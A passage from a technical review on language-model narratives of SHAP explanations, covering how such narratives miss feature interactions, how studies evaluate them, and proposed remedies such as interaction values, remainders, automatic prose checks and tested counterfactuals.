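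Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for changing one concept at a time, which can't show whether an explanation captures interactions. Their changed cases come from real data and differ from the original in up to two features. But their questions have yes-or-no answers, and nobody knows which interactions the language models use. None of the other studies in this section tested readers on a model with known interactions either. These studies can show whether explanations help in general, but not how much a hidden interaction worsens readers' predictions.

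A low score also doesn't show which step failed. To find out, researchers could have a program make the same predictions by adding up the SHAP values. The program's mistakes would come from the table, and any further mistakes in the reader's predictions would come from the narrator or the reader.

### Putting attributions into words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, used the two-round test to compare attributions written as prose with reasons that language models give for their own answers. Three small open models answered both questions in each of 1,204 pairs about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer. GPT-5-mini saw a model's first answer, with or without an explanation of it, and predicted the second.

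The attributions came from MExGen, which changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. The paper treats it as a version of SHAP for generated text. Some explanations used a fixed template to present the most influential sentence, the most influential words, or both. For another version, GPT-4o-mini was told to rewrite the selected evidence as one fluent sentence and add nothing. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

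| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template with top words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's reasons, given after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The fluent version added about 2 points on average, compared with 14 for the clumsy template that quotes the top sentence. The rewriting may have dropped wording that GPT-5-mini needed. This suggests that a narrator of SHAP values can lose useful information even if it adds nothing false.

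Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions the most, but much of the improvement wasn't specific to the model being explained. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18. It probably helped mainly by pointing out what the passage does and doesn't contain. In one example, the reasoning notes that the passage contains nothing about the office in the second question, which nearly reveals the answer.

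The test is also of little use for studying interactions, because the second question is a new question about the same passage. The researchers did not remove or change the evidence that the explanation mentions, so readers never had to work out how two pieces of it combine.

### Five tasks without a measurable benefit

*Quality Without Usefulness*, from May 2026, tested SHAP narratives. Its model forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives explaining the forecasts for 60 different weeks. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgments in total. In the comparisons below, they always saw the features and SHAP values, so the only difference was the narrative.

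| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the experiment with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing three features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after five examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast based on distorted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

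Only the last difference is statistically significant, and there the narratives did harm. The researchers had lowered the figures for past consumption in cold weeks and raised them in warm weeks. The SHAP values and narratives described the resulting forecasts without warning that the inputs were odd, and the judges then accepted more of the forecasts as reliable. For ordinary weeks, narratives raised the share of forecasts that the judges correctly accepted from 95.0% to 98.3%.

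I would give the other results less weight than the paper does. Three of the tasks were to estimate how far the forecast was from the household's actual consumption, which SHAP values don't show. In the two experiments at the top of the table, 29 of the 60 forecasts fell into the same error range. A judge who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, better than any result in those two rows. The task was probably too hard for any explanation of the model to help.

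Only the task with changed features measures simulatability, and its result is inconclusive. With a narrative, the odds of a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 21% lower to 2.4 times as high as without one. The judges also had to predict only the direction of the change, which may not reveal an interaction at all.

The evidence on confidence is mixed too. In the control experiment, some judges read a placebo, a narrative written for a different week, to test whether the content matters or any explanatory text has the same effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo.

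The paper concludes that adding text raises confidence, whatever the text says. That may be true, but only the increase for the right narrative was statistically significant, and the increase for the wrong one narrowly missed significance. The wrong narrative, which served as the control, described another week but still contained general information about the same model. In the first task in the table, most of the rise in confidence came from the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and the narrative did not add significantly to it. Confidence didn't rise significantly in the tasks with changed features or worked examples.

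A bigger limitation is that the judges were language models, which can read a SHAP table without help and so gain little from prose that repeats it. The paper suggests that fluent text would mislead people even more. That may be true, but people who can't read the table also have more to gain from a narrative.

### What quality ratings measure

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, had already studied what makes such narratives score well. They produced 660 explanations of electricity forecasts, varying the forecasting model, the narrator and the prompt. They also varied whether the narrator received SHAP values, values from LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), or neither. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

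| Narrator received | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME values | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| Neither | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Only the ratings of relevance to experts differed significantly, and the difference was small. A narrator without attributions had no direct information about how the forecasting model had used each feature, so it guessed any reasons it gave from the context. Raters still scored its narratives about the same. Even the accuracy rating barely changed, because it measures agreement with the information the narrator received, and a narrator that receives less information has fewer chances to contradict it.

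The choice of narrator mattered far more. Average ratings ranged from 3.90 for Llama 3 8B to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1. If removing the SHAP values barely lowers the ratings, a high rating is no evidence that a narrative is faithful to the model, though the ratings probably measure writing and general knowledge well enough. Expert ratings of narratives that mention interactions need a similar control.

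Asking a language model directly about faithfulness doesn't solve the problem. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities, including how closely they reflect the explained model's real reasoning. For SHAP and LIME explanations, they compared the faithfulness ratings with scores on a deletion test, which removes the most important features first. The correlation was −0.13, so explanations that did better on the deletion test did not tend to get higher ratings.

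The deletion test isn't a reliable standard for judging the ratings either, because it can miss interactions. But there is also reason to doubt the ratings themselves, because the type of explanation accounted for about 87% of the variation in rated faithfulness, and the prompt to GPT-5.4 included the name of the method that had produced the explanation. GPT-5.4 may have been rating the reputation of SHAP or LIME as much as the explanation itself.

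Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate four of the text explanations. The average ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.69, which the researchers consider strong agreement. This figure combines all eight qualities, so it could mostly come from both people and GPT-5.4 rating the explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness in deciding what to do. Agreement with people is also evidence only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

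### When narratives helped people

The best evidence in favour of narratives comes from the SHAPstories surveys by Martens and colleagues. Lay readers found the stories convincing in 93% of cases, and data scientists in 78%. About 80% of the lay readers said the stories made them more confident in their understanding, compared with 39% of the data scientists. Five of the 36 data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct.

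Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension. They asked 68 people four questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot, using a different applicant each time.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
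| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (correct = same as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences for the first two questions are statistically significant, and the question about changing two features is close to a simulatability test. These results suggest that prose helps people who struggle with SHAP plots, a benefit that tests with language models as judges would probably miss.

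The study doesn't show that those participants learned how the features combine. The question is about the likely effect on the decision, not the size of the change. In all three lending models, low debt and long employment together reduce the risk, so a reader could answer correctly without knowing which model the lender uses. The study also compared stories with plots rather than with no explanation, so it can't be used to calculate the simulatability gain.

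The surveys also show why researchers shouldn't rely on what readers say about an explanation. In the comprehension study, 72% preferred the stories for speed, but people took about 11% longer to answer with a story than with a plot.

### Many SHAP tables and an illusion of understanding

A data scientist might notice an interaction by comparing different people's SHAP values, but an applicant who gets one letter can't make that comparison. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, let people without technical training make it, using tables instead of prose. The model was a random forest that predicted loan defaults from seven features. Participants saw 16 applicants at a time, with colours showing each feature's SHAP value. They could load more applicants or invent their own and see what the model predicted.

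Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. After exploring the tables, they answered eight questions about the model's predictions for new applicants. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Everyone saw SHAP values before the test, so the study can't show how much the values helped.

Participants thought they understood the model better than they did, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. On a scale from 1 to 7, the online group rated their understanding at 4.33 on average after seeing only the predictions and at 4.75 after exploring the SHAP values. The average hardly changed after they took the test, but it fell to 3.64 once they saw their results.

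The six moderated participants who described their thinking aloud all noticed that the features interacted, usually because a SHAP value looked out of line with the others, but they often over- or underestimated how much the interactions mattered. Some remembered a rule about two features, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that a third feature, such as gender, also mattered. Chromik and colleagues didn't measure the interactions, so it is unclear how many of the wrong predictions the interactions caused.

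## Giving the narrator interactions, remainders and checks

Some proposed remedies give the narrator a better table, others check the finished prose, and others run the model again. Remedies for errors the narrator adds usually don't fix errors it inherits from the SHAP table, and vice versa.

### Interaction values in the prompt

The obvious remedy for an inherited error is to put interaction values in the prompt. Rezaei and colleagues tried this in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*. Their model predicts the bit error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong, for a proposed route through an optical network. Its twelve features include the route's length and the number of fibre spans.

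DeepSeek-R1 explained 40 predictions using two different prompts. The baseline prompt listed the SHAP values and asked for a short explanation. The new prompt assigned a role, explained how to read the signs, broke the task into steps and specified the answer's format. It also listed SHAP interaction values for pairs of features.

Two senior researchers rated the explanations in random order, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They rated correctness (whether the text reflects the SHAP output), scope (whether it picks out the most important parts) and usefulness.

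| | Plain prompt, SHAP values only | Structured prompt with interaction values |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Scope | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness (0 to 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Two raters each rated 40 predictions per prompt, giving 80 ratings, so correctness differs by a single rating and scope by five. Usefulness rose by 0.61 points, which the paper reports as 12.2%, meaning a share of the five-point scale. That gain looks the most reliable of the three, but individual ratings varied widely and Rezaei and colleagues report no significance test.

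The study also can't show that the interaction values caused the improvement, because the structured prompt might have done as well without them. A third prompt with the same structure but no interaction values would have tested this. The correctness ratings don't help either, since the raters compared each explanation with the SHAP output, not with the model.

The prompt also had DeepSeek-R1 consult the interaction values only when a feature's effect contradicted domain knowledge, and then revise its conclusion. In lending models A, B and C, high debt and short employment both have positive SHAP values, as expected, so a narrator following this instruction would never consult the interaction value, which is the only number that distinguishes the models. The instruction could also do harm, because a surprising sign may come from a feature's separate effect, and a narrator looking for an interaction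 to explain it will probably find one.

Two explanations of the same route show how little the SHAP values constrain the advice. The number of spans had a SHAP value of −0.0033 in both. DeepSeek-R1 concluded with the plain prompt that more spans would reduce errors, but with the structured prompt it concluded that fewer would, and recommended going below six. The second conclusion makes more sense to an engineer, but neither follows from the SHAP value, and DeepSeek-R1 had not run the predictive model with a different number of spans.

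Listing SHAP values next to interaction values can also mislead the narrator. Rezaei and colleagues describe a SHAP value as a feature's isolated contribution, but it already includes half of each of its pairwise interactions. A narrator that follows this description will count joint effects twice. For model B, it would add 20 + 20 + 40 and get 80 points, although the risk rose by only 40. The prompt should instead list each feature's standalone effect next to the interactions.

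### Three letters for three models

With that change, the three lending models no longer share a table.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt alone | +20 | 0 | +40 |
| Short employment alone | +20 | 0 | +40 |
| Interaction | 0 | +40 | −40 |
| Total rise in risk | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The narrator can now write a different letter for each model. All three letters would begin, "Your predicted risk of default is 50%. For an applicant with low debt and long employment, it would be 10%." They would continue as follows:

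- **Model A:** "Your high debt added 20 points and your short employment added another 20. Each would have added the same amount without the other. With low debt, your predicted risk would have been 30%."
- **Model B:** "Neither high debt nor short employment raises the predicted risk by itself, but together they raise it by 40 points. With either low debt or long employment, your predicted risk would have been 10%."
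- **Model C:** "High debt is enough to raise the predicted risk to 50%, and so is short employment. Having both does not raise it further. If only your debt had been low, your predicted risk would still have been 50%. With low debt and long employment, it would have been 10%."

A program can calculate the predictions for low debt before the narrator starts, by adding the effect of short employment alone to 10%. The letters need no technical terms and answer the question an applicant is most likely to ask. Nobody has tested such letters on applicants.

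A narrator that read out the new table could still mislead. For model C, it might write, "The combination of high debt and short employment lowered your risk by 40 points." This agrees with the table, but it sounds as though having both problems helped, when the −40 only corrects for counting the same rise in risk twice.

Tables with more features can be worse. In the earlier model where risk rises only if an applicant has high debt, short employment and a missed payment, several indices give each feature a "main effect" of −10 points. Researchers report such main effects, for example in *Academic resilience in the Latin America region post COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), a study of students.

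A narrator that followed this table would write, "Your high debt by itself lowered your predicted risk by 10 points, but it raised your risk in combination with your other problems." The first half is false, because high debt never lowers the risk in this model. An applicant could reasonably conclude that high debt helps people with long employment and no missed payments.

The narrator should therefore leave out a feature's main effect unless a program has run the model with only that feature changed. Here the model would return 10%, and the narrator could truthfully write in the letter that high debt alone does not raise the risk.

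### Declaring a remainder

A table of single features and pairs has no separate entry for a three-way interaction. Another remedy is to report how much of the prediction the named terms leave unexplained, and not use an additive narrative if that remainder is large.

SHAP values can't supply the remainder, because they always add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its baseline. *NEURON*, which describes the clinical system, reports an "additivity gap" of 0.000 for SHAP over 30 runs, as the efficiency property guarantees. The gap would also be zero for all three lending models.

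A lender can compute a more informative remainder by changing each feature alone from the reference applicant's value, adding up the separate effects, and subtracting the sum from the total rise:

$$\text{remainder} = v(N) - \sum_{i \in N} v(\{i\})$$

The remainder is 40 − 40 = 0 for model A, 40 − 0 = 40 for model B and 40 − 80 = −40 for model C. In B and C, it is as large in magnitude as the whole rise, so the program should tell the narrator not to list separate contributions. With eleven features and one reference applicant, the calculation takes only 13 runs of the model.

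Deciding what counts as a large remainder is harder. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk keep a remainder in the ledger behind each explanation. For one student, the estimated benefit of the mathematics courses was 0.2150, the average was 0.2289 and the remainder was 0.0201. The remainder was larger than the 0.0139 gap between the student's estimate and the average, but only about 10% of the total size of all the entries. A rule that blocked a narrative when the remainder exceeded 20% would block this one if the percentage were taken of the gap, but allow it if it were taken of the total. A limit in percentage points would avoid this problem.

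The letter about this student also never mentions the remainder. It gives the estimate, the average and five contributions, and someone who added them up would get 0.1949 instead of 0.2150. The remainder appears only in a separate calculation that the audit checks, so it doesn't help someone who reads only the letter.

The ledger lists at most five terms, so its remainder includes both small effects left out for brevity and interactions it doesn't capture. It would also help if the lender reported these separately, with the total for all unlisted features on one line and the joint effects on another. The first line matters most when the list covers very few of the model's features. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding bank accounts that criminals use to move money. In that system, the narrator receives 10 of 280 SHAP values.

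Even a well-defined remainder can be zero when features interact, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out. A large remainder is a reason to doubt an additive narrative, but it doesn't show how the features combine. The additive share for a whole population can't replace the remainder, since that share may not hold for a particular applicant.

### Checking the finished prose

None of this stops a narrator from reversing a sign. Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks on every narrative, with a fixed template as the fallback if one fails:

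- **Membership:** every feature in the narrative was among those in the prompt.
- **Direction:** the narrative gives each feature the same direction as the table.
- **Coverage:** the narrative mentions the most important feature.

The Phi-2 narrative about the $92,000 loan fails the membership, coverage and direction checks. A program can check membership and coverage by searching for feature names, which takes little compute and no model calls. Pratama and Tseng say the same of all three checks, but direction is harder to check in free prose, and most researchers use a second language model to extract it.

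When a narrative fails a check, the narrator can revise it before the system falls back on the template. He and Martens sent the mismatches back to the narrator and asked for a revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, two revisions reduced the number of narratives with reported errors from 30 to 3 out of 100, and sign accuracy reached 100%. The feedback named only the feature and the type of error. When they added a critic that spelled out the corrections, eight or nine narratives still had reported errors, partly because the extractor misread more of them.

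These results may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the same extractor found the errors and scored the final versions. A narrator could score higher by writing text that the extractor parses more easily. Such text is mostly better for people too, since it tends to use plain phrases such as "the second most impactful factor".

In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) labelled explanations by three open-weight language models by hand and found errors in 22% to 41% of them. They then compared their labels with the verdicts of a second language model, which accepted or rejected each explanation. In the best pairing, Qwen3 30B checked 940 explanations by gpt-oss 20B, of which 209 were faulty. The paper's table implies that it rejected 182 of the faulty explanations, although the text gives 164. It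 also rejected 18 of the 731 good ones. By the table's figures, faulty explanations fell from 22% of those written to under 4% of those accepted.

How many errors a checker catches depends heavily on the model used. DeepSeek-R1 14B rejected only nine of the same 209 faulty explanations. The error rates may also differ for letters to applicants, because the study's SHAP task was to describe which features matter to a model overall rather than explain individual predictions.

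A perfect score doesn't rule out the inherited error. The original lending letter, which assigns 20 points to each problem, passes all three checks for models A, B and C, but it misleads applicants about B and C.

Checks against the SHAP table could block a better letter. The letter for model B says that neither problem raises the risk by itself, but the SHAP table lists +20 for each. A program that compares directions feature by feature could easily count this as two errors. It would then discard the true letter and print the template: "High debt: +20 points. Short employment: +20 points." If the narrator receives interaction values, the check has to use them too, and the extractor needs a way to record joint claims about two features.

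*Detection, Attribution, Narration* uses softer controls, a prompt that forbids speculation and limits the narrator to citing the ten listed features, and periodic expert ratings of the narratives. The Phi-2 case shows that a restrictive prompt is not enough, and the experts could not notice a missing interaction unless they also saw how the model responds to changes in its inputs.

### Describing changes that a program has tested

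A narrative can explain a counterfactual instead of a SHAP table, as Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*. In their income data, for example, changing a person's age and type of work may flip the predicted income class. One small language model drafts three explanations of the flip, and another merges them into one.

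The program has already run the model on the changed case, so the main claim is true of the model if the narrator copies it correctly. To check the copying, Giorgi and colleagues count how many features have the right old and new values, how many narratives get every value right, and how often both predictions are right. Their program reads the values and predictions from a structured summary that the language model writes with its explanation, so it could miss a mistake that appears only in the prose.

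This removes the inherited error for the change in question, but one counterfactual may not reveal how the features combine. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. In model B, low debt is enough for approval. In models A and C, the applicant needs both low debt and long employment, so a letter describing the smallest sufficient change would be the same for both models. The letter would be true, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that low debt alone achieves half of the combined reduction in risk in model A and none of it in model C.

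Testing each of the two changes alone and then both together takes three runs and distinguishes all three models. With eleven features, testing every single change and every pair takes 66 runs. A computer can do this easily, but a letter has room for only a few results, so the lender should choose changes that applicants can realistically make.

The narrator should never guess these results. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked GPT-3.5 what would have happened to loans under different conditions, such as an interest rate of 13.08% instead of 14.99%. The prompt included a statistical model's prediction, but GPT-3.5's answers agreed with that model only 53.8% of the time. Disagreement wasn't necessarily a mistake in that study, because the researchers wanted to forecast what real borrowers would do, but it would be a mistake in a letter about what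 the lender's model would predict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations of language models, points out that one can run the counterfactual instead of asking about it.

Even true counterfactuals can mislead readers. *Show Me How* (2025) reports that novices tended to rely too much on counterfactual explanations that a language model had expanded, although the study didn't measure this directly. An applicant who reads that low debt would have meant a 10% risk may take it as a promise about their next application, but the lender could retrain the model before then.

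### Narrators that argue with the explanation

Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, want language models to act as devil's advocates. They suggest prompting the model to present rival explanations, point out where SHAP simplifies, or describe small changes that would flip the decision. They haven't tested these prompts and call for experiments. They also warn that people may not like the result, because users in an earlier study gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance on AI.

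A sceptical narrator that has only the SHAP table still gets the same input for models A, B and C. It can warn that debt and employment may interact, and the chatbot study by Xuan and colleagues suggests such warnings help some readers. But the warning would be a false alarm for model A, and it wouldn't distinguish model B from model C.

Some of the suggested prompts could add errors. One sample output includes the claim that the decision would flip if a feature fell by 10%, which a narrator without access to the model would have to make up. Another includes a warning that SHAP assumes independent features, but this concerns correlation rather than interaction. A devil's advocate would be much more useful if it could run the model on altered inputs and report the results.

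### Models with fewer interactions to explain

The lender can also choose a model that is easier to describe. If the model adds up one curve per feature, there are no interactions for the narrator to leave out. If it also includes terms for pairs of features, the lender can plot each term as a heatmap and give it to the narrator. Both kinds of model are often accurate enough for tabular data, as Enouen and Liu note.

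Letters about such a model can still be wrong. A positive contribution doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and narrators can reverse signs, so the checks remain necessary.

Yes-or-no outcomes raise a subtler difficulty, because additive models usually add on the log-odds scale, while letters give percentages. Suppose the risk of default is 10% for a borrower with neither of two problems, and each problem triples the odds. The risk is then 25% with one problem and 50% with both. The model is additive in log-odds, but in percentage points each problem adds 15 alone and the two add 40 together, an interaction of 10. SHAP values computed on the percentages would be 20 points each, although removing either problem would lower the risk by 25 points. A letter that gives the three predicted risks avoids this difficulty.

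Simpler models may also be less accurate. Pratama and Tseng compared their ensemble with logistic regression, which is additive in log-odds, on 6,517 loans that included 1,422 defaults. Logistic regression missed 473 defaults and wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers, while the ensemble missed 364 and wrongly flagged 40. Gosiewska and Biecek found that allowing interactions improved model performance in their benchmark.

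Logistic regression also forces each numeric feature to follow a straight line, so interactions may account for only part of the gap. The most complex model caught only six more defaults than a random forest. Pratama and Tseng didn't try a model with flexible curves and a few pairwise interactions, which is the comparison a lender would need. If such a model matched the ensemble, the lender could use it to make the decisions and give the narrator the model's actual terms instead of SHAP values.
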